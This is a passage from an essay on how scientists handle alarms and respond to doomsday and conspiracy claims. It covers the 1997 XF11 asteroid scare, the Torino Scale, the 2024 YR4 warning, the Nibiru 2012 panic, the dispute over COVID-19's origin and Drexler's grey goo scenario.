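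On 11 March 1998 Marsden made an announcement that attracted far more attention, about 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across that Jim Scotti had discovered from Kitt Peak, Arizona, the previous December. Marsden had recalculated its orbit using new positions just sent to him by an astronomer in Texas, and found that it would pass about 46,000 kilometres from Earth on 26 October 2028. He published this in an IAU circular for urgent news without asking anyone to check it, and wrote that an approach closer than the Moon was "virtually certain". He added in a note for the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". The press officer of the American Astronomical Society sent the note to science journalists, and the story made headlines around the world.

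Marsden gave no probability, but other astronomers used his figures to calculate one of at least 1 in 1,000. Their simple estimate treated the region where the asteroid might be as a circle, but it was a strip more than a thousand times as long as it was wide, and Earth lay outside it. Yeomans and his colleague Paul Chodas established this the same evening. Marsden had not yet released the newest positions, so they started with the older ones and found that the chance of a collision was effectively zero. When he sent the rest about two hours later, they confirmed the result within 15 minutes. Two colleagues urged Marsden to publish a correction that night, but he refused.

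The next day Eleanor Helin, also at JPL, found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. Using these, Marsden's team and Yeomans's both calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres, about two and a half times the distance to the Moon. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

Chapman argues that astronomers could have excluded a collision without the old photographs that many journalists credited with ruling it out. The photographs changed the expected miss distance a great deal, but Karri Muinonen of the University of Helsinki later calculated that observations made by 22 December 1997 were already enough to put the chance of a collision below 1 in 10<sup>42</sup>. Nobody had done that calculation in the two and a half months before the announcement, because nobody had the job or the money to do it. If Chapman is right, astronomers needed better checking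 more than new observations.

Chapman is a critic of Marsden and reports his side mainly to answer it. Marsden maintained that the right response to doubt is to get more data, and he had published partly to prompt other astronomers to look for it. He later showed that, on the data he had in March, the asteroid might have passed through a "keyhole" in 2028, a small region where Earth's gravity would have set it on course to hit Earth in 2037 or 2040. Chodas agreed that the chance of this had been about 1 in 100,000 until the 1990 photographs ruled it out. But that is roughly the chance that some undiscovered asteroid of similar size will hit Earth in any given year, so it hardly justified the headlines. Chapman also criticises Yeomans for telling colleagues "that's zero folks" the same evening, while an error in a plotting program was still confusing his team. The chance that someone has made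 a mistake is much larger than a calculated chance of less than one in a billion.

Marsden had named a day and defended his claim after colleagues refuted it, and both are on the list of millenarian marks. But others in his field could repeat the calculation, and they contradicted him within hours even though he was the leading authority on the subject.

### Checking without secrecy

After the scare, NASA suggested that astronomers should tell its officials about a predicted impact about 24 hours before telling the public. Critics complained of secrecy. In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried to set a better example. He had calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one in a billion chance of hitting Earth several decades later. He sent his paper to colleagues, gave them two weeks to object, and then put it on his website without publicity. Benny Peiser, who ran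 an internet newsletter on the subject, found it there and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers picked up the story.

The IAU still chose confidential review. Under its *Position Statement* (2001), anyone who predicted a serious impact could send the data and calculations to five specialists, who would normally reply within 72 hours. The procedure was voluntary, and those who used it could publish regardless of the reviewers' conclusions. *The IAU Role* (Engvold, 2007) includes a 2006 discussion in which the astronomer Alan Harris said that the committee "backfired on us" because it was evaluating possible collisions essentially in secret.

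By then a second calculation had replaced the committee. From 2002 two teams, one in Italy and one at JPL, ran separate software on the same public observations. They compared their results for the most important cases and posted them within minutes of finding that they agreed. Anyone could download the Italian software and repeat the work, and a few people did. Giovanni Valsecchi, one of the Italian astronomers, said in the same discussion that it is secrecy to withhold a confirmed result, but not to hold back a doubtful one while checking it. That distinction is easier to defend when the data are public and the delay is short, though a conspiracy theorist may still not accept it.

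In January 2004, about 36 hours before President George W. Bush was due to give a speech on space policy, telescopes in New Mexico recorded an object that led to another prediction of an impact. Astronomers ruled out the impact in less than half a day, but SpaceRef reports that their work was still unofficial and often unfunded.

### The Torino Scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a hazard index in 1997. Astronomers endorsed a revised version at a meeting in Turin in June 1999 and named it after the city. The Torino Scale rates a possible impact in the next hundred years with a whole number from 0 to 10, according to its probability and energy. An object that will burn up in the atmosphere scores 0 even if it is certain to arrive. The table condenses the current wording in *Torino Scale* by CNEOS, the NASA centre at JPL that calculates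 the odds of an impact.

| Level | What it means | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter | None |
| 1 (green) | A routine discovery; collision extremely unlikely | No cause for public attention |
| 2 (yellow) | A somewhat close pass; collision very unlikely | Attention by astronomers only |
| 3 (yellow) | At least a 1% chance of local destruction | Attention by the public and officials if less than 10 years away |
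| 4 (yellow) | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation | The same as for level 3 |
| 5 (orange) | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Governments may need plans if less than 10 years away |
| 6 (orange) | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Governments may need plans if less than 30 years away |
| 7 (orange) | An unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe this century | International planning |
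| 8, 9, 10 (red) | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects | None given |

An asteroid's Torino Scale rating doesn't depend on how much time is left before the possible impact, though the advice that accompanies it does. Specialists also use the Palermo Scale, which takes time into account and compares each threat with the background risk from other asteroids. Having two scales caused trouble in July 2002, when an asteroid called 2002 NT7 became the first to score above zero on the Palermo Scale. Prominent British and American news media treated this as alarming, although the asteroid was on the border between 0 and 1 on the Torino Scale. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, point out that the Palermo Scale was only a year old, so being the first meant little. They advise astronomers to do as seismologists do, who argue about their scales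 among themselves and give the public a single number.

The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reports that the Torino Scale's original description of levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", sometimes caused more public alarm than astronomers had expected. Astronomers changed it to "meriting attention by astronomers" and added that new observations will most likely bring the level back to 0. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, they did not change the underlying calculations. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Yeomans compares an early warning to a forecast for a hurricane far out in the Atlantic that might still hit Miami.

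Astronomers who issue a warning and predict that it will disappear also commit themselves to what must happen if the asteroid really is going to hit. Further observations must then push the probability of impact towards 100%, and everyone will be able to watch that happen. This answers a sceptic who might object that a warning predicted to disappear can never fail.

### Why the odds climb and then collapse

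When astronomers project an asteroid's orbit years ahead, the places it could be on the day of the encounter usually form a long, thin strip. Suppose that Earth lies on this strip and that every position along it is equally likely. Then

chance of impact = width of Earth ÷ length of the strip.

Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the strip is 1,000,000 kilometres long, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. New observations might shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. It rises because astronomers have ruled out many of the paths on which the asteroid would miss, not because the asteroid has changed course. If further observations shorten the strip so that Earth lies outside it, the chance drops to zero.

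That doesn't mean the probability of impact will rise on average. Before the strip shrinks from 1,000,000 to 400,000 kilometres, Earth has roughly a 40% chance of still being on it afterwards, so the average of the possible results is 0.4 × 3.2% + 0.6 × 0, or 1.3% again. If each night's observations shorten the strip by only a tenth, Earth has about a 90% chance of staying on it each time, so the probability rises slightly on most nights until it suddenly drops to zero. People following the news would see a steady trend towards disaster, even though the chance of a drop to zero balanced each rise.

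Most newly discovered asteroids never show this pattern. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) notes that the odds usually fall as observations come in. This is probably because the first few nights of observation shorten the strip so much that it no longer includes Earth. A climb in the odds is typical of asteroids that pass close enough to stay in the news.

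The real calculation also accounts for positions near the middle of the strip being more likely than those at its ends, and for Earth's gravity pulling in some objects that would otherwise just miss. For an asteroid approaching at 13 kilometres a second, as 2024 YR4 would, gravity makes Earth about 30% wider as a target.

### The test: 2024 YR4

Anyone can read the odds online, but formal warnings to governments come from the International Asteroid Warning Network, a NASA-coordinated group of observatories and space agencies. *The IAU and hazardous Near Earth Objects* (van der Hucht, 2019) traces the network to UN discussions that began in 1999. The network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It notifies the UN's space office and a group of space agencies that would plan any mission to deflect the object. UN-SPIDER's *Near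 Earth Objects* gives a 10% chance of impact as the threshold for planning on the ground.

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting on 22 December 2032. By 27 January the chance had passed 1%, and since the asteroid appeared to be more than 50 metres across, its rating rose to level 3. Only Apophis had ever been rated higher, reaching level 4 in December 2004 with a chance of impact that peaked at 2.7%. Its rating was at its highest when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck, and the media hardly reported on the asteroid, so astronomers learned little about how the public would react to such a warning.

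By 2025 three teams were calculating the odds, including one at the European Space Agency (ESA). In the week before the warning, their estimates ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, records that they compared their data and agreed to accept small differences, but to cross 1% at the same time. This prevented a day when one agency announced level 3 and another did not, but it also meant that their agreement on the date was not independent confirmation. They still published different peaks on 18 February: 3.1% at JPL, 2.8% at ESA and 2.3% at the original Italian centre.

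The network had sent its first formal warning on 29 January. By 20 February the odds were well below 1%, and on 24 February, when they were 0.004%, it sent a second notice saying that the asteroid posed no significant threat. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) dates the formal exclusion of a 2032 impact to 8 March. Meanwhile the chance of a collision with the Moon was rising. It reached 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025, and stayed there while the asteroid was too faint to follow. By February 2026 astronomers had ruled out that collision too.

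### What the public heard

NASA made few public statements at first because it expected the odds of an impact to fall and did not want to overdramatise them. ESA published more, and sooner. Its staff advised colleagues to point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Journalists kept asking both agencies why the probability changed. NASA also declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might fall because it thought doing so was premature, but an amateur put a fairly accurate one online. A newspaper then redrew that map and wrongly added several countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

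Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success", with most reporting accurate and unsensational. He was an Air Force colonel on a fellowship in the NASA office that had run the response, so his judgment is partly the office's assessment of itself. He interviewed 36 specialists and drew on some 900 emails. He also checked whether 70 major articles gave the agencies credit, but that check did not measure what readers believed. His main proposal on communication was modest. NASA could approve a page of basic facts in advance, so that staff could post them without waiting for permission.

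There is little evidence of how the public reacted. NASA's posts on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) mentions some alarm and people online wondering whether it was time to act. It also cites a 2023 Pew poll, taken before the asteroid was discovered, in which 60% of Americans wanted planetary defence to be a top priority for NASA. People had at least largely stopped laughing at the subject, and Jared Isaacman, then expected to become NASA's next head, wrote near the peak that the work seemed "disproportionately underfunded".

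### What the scale depends on

The scale is only as reliable as the probability estimate it uses. Binzel gave 1997 XF11 a 3.5 on his original five-point index because he used a mistaken estimate that its chance of impact was 1 in 1,000. A field with no agreed way to calculate its probabilities, such as AI safety, could publish a similar scale, but its levels would reflect people's opinions.

An early answer also matters, but astronomers could not count on one for 2024 YR4. In early February, Farnocchia's simulations suggested that the odds of impact would probably fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. There was also a real possibility that the asteroid would fade from view that spring before astronomers knew whether it would hit. They would then have had to wait until it returned in 2028, four years before the possible impact. Radar at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico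 could probably have settled the matter within a week of discovery, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020. Astronomers also searched for images from the asteroid's earlier visits in 2016 and 2020, which might have settled it, but found none they trusted. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric Follow-up of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, stress the value of public image archives for such searches.

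Astronomers have issued too few high-level warnings for anyone to judge from the outcomes whether their probabilities are accurate. Two asteroids have reached level 3 or above, with peaks of 2.7% and 3.1%, and even if both figures were right, there was only about a 6% chance that at least one would hit. Confidence in the probabilities has to come from the physics of orbits, which engineers also use to guide spacecraft. Someone who only counts outcomes would see two warnings and no impacts, which looks much like the record of a prophet whose predictions failed. David Morrison predicted in 2006 that the hardest cases to explain would be possible impacts decades away whose odds rise to a few percent and then vanish. New telescopes may make warnings more common. Asteroids now reach level 1 two or three times a year, and some specialists Borzych interviewed expect that to become once a month.

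## Answering doomsday and conspiracy stories: Nibiru and the origin of COVID-19

Astronomers have also had to answer alarms that they did not raise. The biggest concerned Nibiru, an imaginary planet that many people expected to hit Earth on 21 December 2012. David Morrison, who had led the campaign for an asteroid survey, spent about five years replying to them. The facts were beyond dispute, and anyone could check them by looking at the sky. Some scientists who replied to stories about the origin of COVID-19 in early 2020 wrote as though the same were true, although the facts were still open to dispute and the public could not easily check them.

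### From Sumer to the internet

*Doomsday 2012, the Planet Nibiru, and Cosmophobia* (Morrison, 2009) traces the Nibiru story to its sources. In *The Twelfth Planet* (1976), the writer Zecharia Sitchin claimed to have translated Sumerian records of a planet that circles the Sun every 3,600 years and whose inhabitants once visited Earth. Scholars who translate Mesopotamian texts disagree. The prediction of a collision came from Nancy Lieder, a self-described psychic, who wrote on her website that aliens had warned her about it. The collision was first predicted for May 2003. When nothing happened, believers moved the date to December 2012, and only later tied it to the Maya calendar. The anthropologist Rosemary Joyce told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists try to calm '2012' hysteria*) that the Maya had predicted nothing for that date, and that the calendar would simply roll over like a car's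 odometer.

This is Barkun's improvisational millennialism, with a failed date quietly replaced. The story also sold well. By June 2009 Amazon listed more than 175 books on the 2012 doomsday. That autumn Sony Pictures promoted its disaster film *2012* with a website for an invented research institute, which had "confirmed" the end of the world with 94% certainty. Visitors could enter a lottery for a place among the survivors.

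### Comet Hale-Bopp and Heaven's Gate

At first, most scientists ignored all this, as they usually ignore astrology. Some astronomers were uneasy because they remembered Comet Hale-Bopp and the Heaven's Gate deaths, according to *Cosmophobia* (Larsen, 2013), a review of the campaign by a physicist who took part in it.

On 14 November 1996 Chuck Shramek, an amateur astronomer in Houston, photographed Comet Hale-Bopp and noticed a Saturn-like object near it. He announced this on Art Bell's late-night radio show, and the object was soon rumoured to be an enormous spacecraft. Astronomers compared the picture with an older survey of the sky and found that the object was a star. The Las Vegas Sun's *Cult UFO belief may stem from Nevada radio show* reports that Shramek's telescope had distorted it. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) published the comparison and a chronology of the rumour in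 *Comet Hale-Bopp and its "mysterious unidentified companions"*. ESO also matched a later photograph of the "companion" to a genuine image from a telescope in Hawaii, to which somebody had added the object.

Heaven's Gate was a small religious group founded in the 1970s that combined Christian prophecy with flying saucers. Its members believed that a spacecraft would take them to a higher level of existence. According to Crime Library's *The Heaven's Gate Cult*, which is not a strong source, they bought a powerful telescope to look for the comet's companion, saw nothing and returned it. The group's own website, which is better evidence of how they thought, carried a notice that whether the comet had a companion was "irrelevant from our perspective", because the comet itself was the sign they had been waiting for. The 39 members died in March 1997 in a rented mansion in California.

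Astronomers had publicly and correctly explained the first photograph months earlier. If the telescope story is true, the members had even tested the claim themselves. Once they had decided that the companion's existence did not matter, no rebuttal could have changed their minds. But astronomers might still help people who had heard the rumour and were unsure.

### What Morrison did

Morrison ran a page called Ask an Astrobiologist on a NASA website. In 2007 he got about one question a week about the 2012 doomsday, and by October 2009 he was getting a dozen a day. Duray, in *The NASA Scientist Who Answers Your 2012 Apocalypse Emails*, puts the total at more than 5,000 in the four years to September 2012. Morrison spent about an hour a day on the questions, mostly on his own initiative.

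Some of the writers were angry. One asked Morrison, "Why are you lying about Nibiru?", in a letter he quotes in Skeptic's *2012 and Counting*. Others were children. A pupil about to start seventh grade wrote, "I can't sleep, I am crying every day". Two teenagers told him that they were thinking of ending their lives to avoid seeing the world end. A teacher reported that two sets of parents had told her they intended to kill their families before the date. Morrison telephoned her to confirm that the message was genuine, and they agreed that she should contact protective services, which she did.

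Because the same questions kept coming back, Morrison collected twenty of them with full answers in *Nibiru and Doomsday 2012* (Morrison, 2009), and published a shorter version that September. He named the people who had started the story, so that worried readers could learn that the same planet had been predicted to arrive in 2003 and had not. He acknowledged that solar storms can damage satellites and occasionally cause blackouts, and that large asteroids do hit Earth, though very rarely. He also gave readers ways to check for themselves.

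Many photographs said to show Nibiru had a bright spot near the Sun. Morrison explained that the spot was lens flare, a reflection inside the camera, which always appears opposite the Sun's image across the centre of the picture and moves when the camera moves. Anyone with a video camera could reproduce it. He also pointed out that some websites posted these pictures of a "second sun" while claiming that Nibiru was too faint to see without a large telescope. In 2008 many sites had predicted that it would be visible to the naked eye by spring 2009, which readers could check by looking at the sky.

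Orbital mechanics makes this a severe test. In September 2009, an object on a 3,600-year orbit that was due to reach Earth in December 2012 would have been only slightly farther from the Sun than Saturn is. People have watched Saturn without telescopes for thousands of years, and a planet of similar size at that distance would also have been easy to see.

When Morrison didn't know something, he found out. Several people asked him about a black rectangle in Google Sky, an online map of the stars, because they thought someone was hiding Nibiru there. He replied that the area was visible from almost everywhere on Earth in winter, but said he was curious too and asked a friend at Google. The rectangle was an error by the software that stitched the images together.

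Other correspondents thought that governments would conceal the planet to prevent panic. Morrison answered that thousands of astronomers around the world would be tracking it and would not keep quiet even if ordered to. The force of this argument comes from the number of people. If each of N people has a small, independent chance p of giving a secret away in any year, then

chance that the secret lasts t years = (1 − p)<sup>N × t</sup>.

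Suppose p, the chance that any one person reveals the secret in a given year, is one in 10,000. A secret shared by 20 people then has a 99% chance of lasting five years. With 10,000 people the chance is below 1%, and with 100,000 it is effectively zero.

Morrison was not always patient. He told readers it was illogical to ask him for proof, since nobody would expect NASA to disprove a report of 50-foot purple elephants in Cleveland. He is right about the burden of proof, but that is little comfort to a frightened twelve-year-old, and he gave the evidence anyway. He called the promoters of the story liars and con-men, but he didn't insult the people who asked whether it was true.

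### Whether it changed minds

Larsen describes the effort against the 2012 story as probably the largest public campaign scientists had ever run against a pseudoscience. Planetariums, museums and astronomical societies joined it. NASA's website about the story had received at least 4.6 million visitors by December 2012, according to ABC News' *Not Happening* (2012). NASA also posted a video called "Why the World Didn't End Yesterday" ten days before the predicted date.

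These figures show how many people wanted an answer, but not how many believed the one they got. Universe Today (2012) cites polls from that autumn in which 10–12% of people doubted that they would survive the date, and Morrison was still getting five or six emails a day. He told Duray that some believers, when told that Nibiru should already be visible, replied that it existed in the fifth dimension. Others cut the NASA logo from the start of his videos and used the footage in their own, with titles saying NASA had confirmed the planet. He sometimes wondered whether his answers had fed a debate that shouldn't have existed. "All I can do is claim authority," he said. That understates the tests he had given people, but it describes fairly well how he looked to someone who distrusted NASA.

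The campaign had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many more people would have believed the story without it. People who wrote to a scientist were also an unusual sample, because they were at least willing to hear from one. December 2012 passed without a mass suicide, but police in China and Brazil had already rounded up members of doomsday groups, and a man in China who stabbed 23 schoolchildren that month had reportedly acted on doomsday rumours. Larsen, a teacher, concluded that astronomers should not just remove a fear but replace it with interest, for instance by letting people who worry about sunspots look at them safely. She reports no trial of this suggestion. The clearest recorded benefit was to individuals, such as the families whose children's teacher wrote to Morrison.

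### The *Lancet* statement

In February 2020, less than two months after the world learned of COVID-19, 27 public health scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, to support colleagues in China who were facing rumours that the virus was man-made. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Questions Linger on COVID's Origin* quotes the sentence that later caused trouble, in which the scientists "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin".

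That wording covers far more than the rumours. A virus could have a non-natural origin because someone released it as a weapon, because researchers altered it and it escaped, or, on a loose reading, because a researcher caught an unaltered bat virus at work. Only the first has to begin with a conspiracy. A laboratory accident may not require a cover-up, at least at first, because an infected researcher could carry a virus home without knowing it.

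Peter Daszak, a British zoologist and then president of EcoHealth Alliance, organised the statement. EcoHealth, a non-profit organisation, had for years funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory from which the virus would have escaped if there had been an accident. All 27 signatories declared no competing interests. U.S. Right to Know's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force* reports that Daszak also drafted the text, and that four more signatories held posts with EcoHealth. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with its own view of the matter, but it worked from the scientists' emails.

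In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum with a fuller disclosure from Daszak and recused him from its task force on the origin of the virus (Times Higher Education, *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter*, 2021). By then he had joined the international team that the World Health Organization (WHO) sent to Wuhan. In a follow-up that July, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans*, he added that neither he nor EcoHealth had taken money from the Chinese government, and the signatories called for a calmer debate. The journalist Ian Birrell replied in *Why won't The Lancet admit it was wrong?* that nobody had done more than Daszak to call the laboratory hypothesis "baloney".

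A denial, like a warning, is evidence only to the extent that people would be less likely to issue it if it were false. Daszak had reasons to deny a laboratory origin whether or not one had occurred. This doesn't make him wrong, and most of the signatories had no such tie. But readers had taken the statement as the judgement of 27 disinterested experts, and learning who had drafted it gave them good reason to give it less weight. Morrison's readers didn't need to know who paid him, because they could see the lens flare he pointed out for themselves.

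### The question reopens

Other scientists had been less certain in private. In 2026 Senator Rand Paul released more than 1,100 pages of the diary of Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during the pandemic. The fullest account of them is Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*, which is openly hostile to Paul. On 31 January 2020 Fauci recorded that virologists thought the virus's furin cleavage site "could not have occurred naturally". The site helps the virus infect human cells, and no other closely related coronavirus is known to have one. After further analysis, the same virologists published a paper in March concluding that the virus was "not a laboratory construct". Fauci later wrote that he was almost certain of a natural origin but kept an open mind.

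It is normal for scientists to change their minds after more analysis. But the public saw the conclusion and not the doubts, and Fauci had asked a colleague to delete an email about those doubts. This allowed Paul to present uncertainty from six years earlier as a cover-up.

During the first year, major news organisations also treated a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory, and Facebook and YouTube removed posts that promoted it. Misinformation researchers did something similar. *Is It All a Conspiracy?*, a 2021 survey of attitudes to vaccination in China, classed the belief that the virus came from a Wuhan research institute as a conspiracy theory, alongside the idea that 5G masts spread it. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2020) reported an experiment comparing messages about an animal (zoonotic) origin with messages about a human-engineered one. An accident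 with an unaltered animal virus doesn't fit neatly into either category.

In June 2021, Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* reported that distinguished scientists, including Fauci, were now taking the lab-leak idea seriously, though it had been derided as fringe a month earlier. Little new evidence had appeared to justify such a large and sudden change of opinion, which suggests that much of the earlier press consensus had rested on deference.

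It is hard to measure how much public trust scientists lost because of this. Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, and 73% in autumn 2023. But people were also arguing about lockdowns, masks and vaccines in those years, so the polls do not show how much of the decline, if any, was due to one letter in a medical journal.

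### The evidence for each origin

The case for a wildlife origin begins with the Huanan market in Wuhan. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, and his colleagues mapped the homes of the earliest known patients and found that they clustered around the market, even the homes of patients with no known link to it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is across the Yangtze from the market. Researchers also found traces of the virus in the corner of the market where traders sold live mammals, together with genetic material from raccoon dogs, civets and other animals that can catch such viruses. Two early lineages of the virus suggest that it jumped to people twice, which would require two separate leaks if it came from a laboratory. Nobody has shown that the institute held a close ancestor of the virus, and the nearest known relative came from bats in Laos.

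Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) quotes Worobey's estimate that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a cluster at the market if the virus had come from a laboratory. This would outweigh almost any prior suspicion of the laboratory, but it assumes that the known cases are a fair sample of the real ones, and the Chinese government controlled the data. Suppose there is a 5% chance that officials looked for patients in a way that would have produced the cluster regardless. The probability of seeing it after a laboratory leak is then about 1 in 20, and the evidence favours the market by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000, which is still substantial. As with the asteroid 1997 XF11, the chance of a mistake in the inputs matters more than the very small probability calculated from them.

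Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, has made the most careful case for a laboratory origin. In 2018 EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and American researchers asked a US defence agency to fund a project that included inserting furin cleavage sites into SARS-like coronaviruses. The agency refused, and there is no proof that anyone did the work, but the virus that appeared in Wuhan a year later had a furin cleavage site. Researchers at the institute reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019. Its database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline around the same time, and the institute has never shared it. The institute did some of its coronavirus research at a biosafety level that critics and some collaborators later considered too low. Nobody has found an infected animal at the market, although investigators of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, found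 comparable evidence quickly. But officials closed the market and removed its animals before anyone tested them, which weakens this last point. Chan says that several natural scenarios remain plausible.

| Claim | What must have happened | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife spillover | The virus passed from a bat or another animal to people, most likely at the market | Best supported by the published data; no infected animal found |
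| Accident with a natural virus | A researcher caught a virus collected from bats | Open; no sign that the institute held a close ancestor |
| Accident with an altered virus | Researchers modified a virus and it escaped | Open; the furin cleavage site is the main argument |
| Planned pandemic | People released the virus on purpose and everyone involved kept quiet | No credible evidence |

### Event 201 and the planned pandemic

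The claims in the table's last row also circulated from the beginning. *COVID-19–Related Infodemic and Its Impact on Public Health* lists stories that the virus was a weapon, a scheme to reduce the population, or a way to sell a vaccine that already existed.

One version concerned Event 201, a pandemic exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held in New York on 18 October 2019. Participants rehearsed a response to a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million. When a real coronavirus appeared about two months later, some people concluded that the organisers had planned it. The Johns Hopkins centre replied in January 2020 that its scenario was fictional and not a forecast.

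The coincidence is almost no evidence of a plan. Preparedness groups had been running exercises for years and would have held this one whether or not anybody was planning a release. After SARS and MERS, a coronavirus was an obvious choice of scenario. The organisers also broadcast the exercise online, which they would be unlikely to do if they were plotting a release.

The claim that the pandemic was planned also depends on secrecy that would be hard to keep. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) modelled how long a mass conspiracy about COVID could last and found that it would soon come to light, even under conditions that favoured the conspirators. The same reasoning is much weaker against the accident hypothesis, because only a handful of people might know about an accident, and fear of punishment would make each of them less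 likely to talk. Chinese police detained Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for warning his colleagues about the disease.

Scientists could therefore have firmly rejected the Event 201 story in 2020 while leaving the accident hypothesis open. Instead, they condemned both as "conspiracy theories." People who later learned that the FBI took the accident hypothesis seriously had less reason to believe scientists about Event 201.

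### Where the dispute stands

In June 2025, after more than three years' work, the WHO's 27-member advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the available evidence favours a spillover from animals, but that the origin will remain unsettled until China provides more data. China has shared only about 20 genetic sequences from the first patients, although doctors took samples from at least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019. Most virologists who study the question are more confident of an animal origin than the advisory group, and some call the evidence overwhelming.

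American intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA and the FBI both think a research-related origin is more likely, the CIA with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence. The WHO group dismissed such assessments as speculative and political. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, including a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that Livermore found all the conditions for an accidental release had been present in Wuhan. That finding shows only that an accident was possible, and The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports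 that Livermore gave both origins equal weight. The agencies have issued no new joint conclusion since the release.

The American government has now made the signatories' mistake in the other direction, by treating the lab leak as settled. In 2025 the White House replaced official pages of COVID-19 information with one entitled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. On 29 July 2026 Fauci appeared before Paul's Senate committee and declined more than 100 times to answer, on the ground that he might incriminate himself. Senators learned nothing at the hearing about where the virus came from, and the committee later voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt. In *Open the Files*, Harrison and Sachs (2026) call instead for an independent inquiry with the power to demand documents, though no American inquiry can compel China to produce its own.

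Scientists who disagree about the origin of COVID-19 can still agree on what to do. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, finds the laboratory argument more convincing, but in the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture making the case that COVID-19 came from a Chinese lab* he recommends both closer surveillance of animal viruses and stricter oversight of research. The virologist Jesse Bloom, who wants the investigation to continue with an open mind, also recommends reducing the risks from both animal viruses and research now.

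## Excluding the founders: nanotechnology and the grey goo scenario

Velikovsky and the promoters of Nibiru were outsiders who had contributed nothing to astronomy. Nanotechnologists, who study and make things measured in billionths of a metre, were in a more awkward position, because the best-known story of how their work might end the world came from Eric Drexler, the American engineer who had made the word "nanotechnology" famous. When that story began to frighten people around 2000, leading scientists in the field declared that Drexler and his followers did not belong in it.

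### Assemblers and grey goo

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Drexler worked on what people could build in space once transport there was cheap. He was also reading about molecular biology, which led him in spring 1977 to the idea of molecular machines that build other molecular machines. Living cells already contain such machines. A ribosome, for example, reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the right order to make a protein. Drexler thought engineers could design machines on the same scale that would make far more than proteins, and he called them assemblers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) defines an assembler as a device that can position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions in almost any environment.

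Drexler presented the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote that with assemblers, people could make almost anything without pollution, settle the solar system, and repair their own cells so well that they might live forever.

A single assembler would be useless, because a machine that handles a few molecules at a time would need ages to build anything large enough to see. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. If each one makes a copy of itself in time T, then after time t

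number of assemblers = 2<sup>t/T</sup>.

Suppose the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One assembler becomes 69 billion in ten hours. If each weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, then after roughly 100 doublings, or 28 hours, they outweigh all the living matter on Earth, which has a dry mass of about a trillion tonnes. Drexler warned that uncontrolled assemblers could consume the biosphere and leave only a "gray goo" of more assemblers.

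The arithmetic alone proves very little. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so by the same formula they could outweigh everything else alive in about 33 hours. They have not done so in billions of years because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler's warning therefore also depended on the claim that engineered machines could outcompete living things. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s, crowding out real ones.

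He thought somebody would build assemblers whatever anyone else decided, so the United States and its allies should work hard on them and regulate them rather than stop the research.

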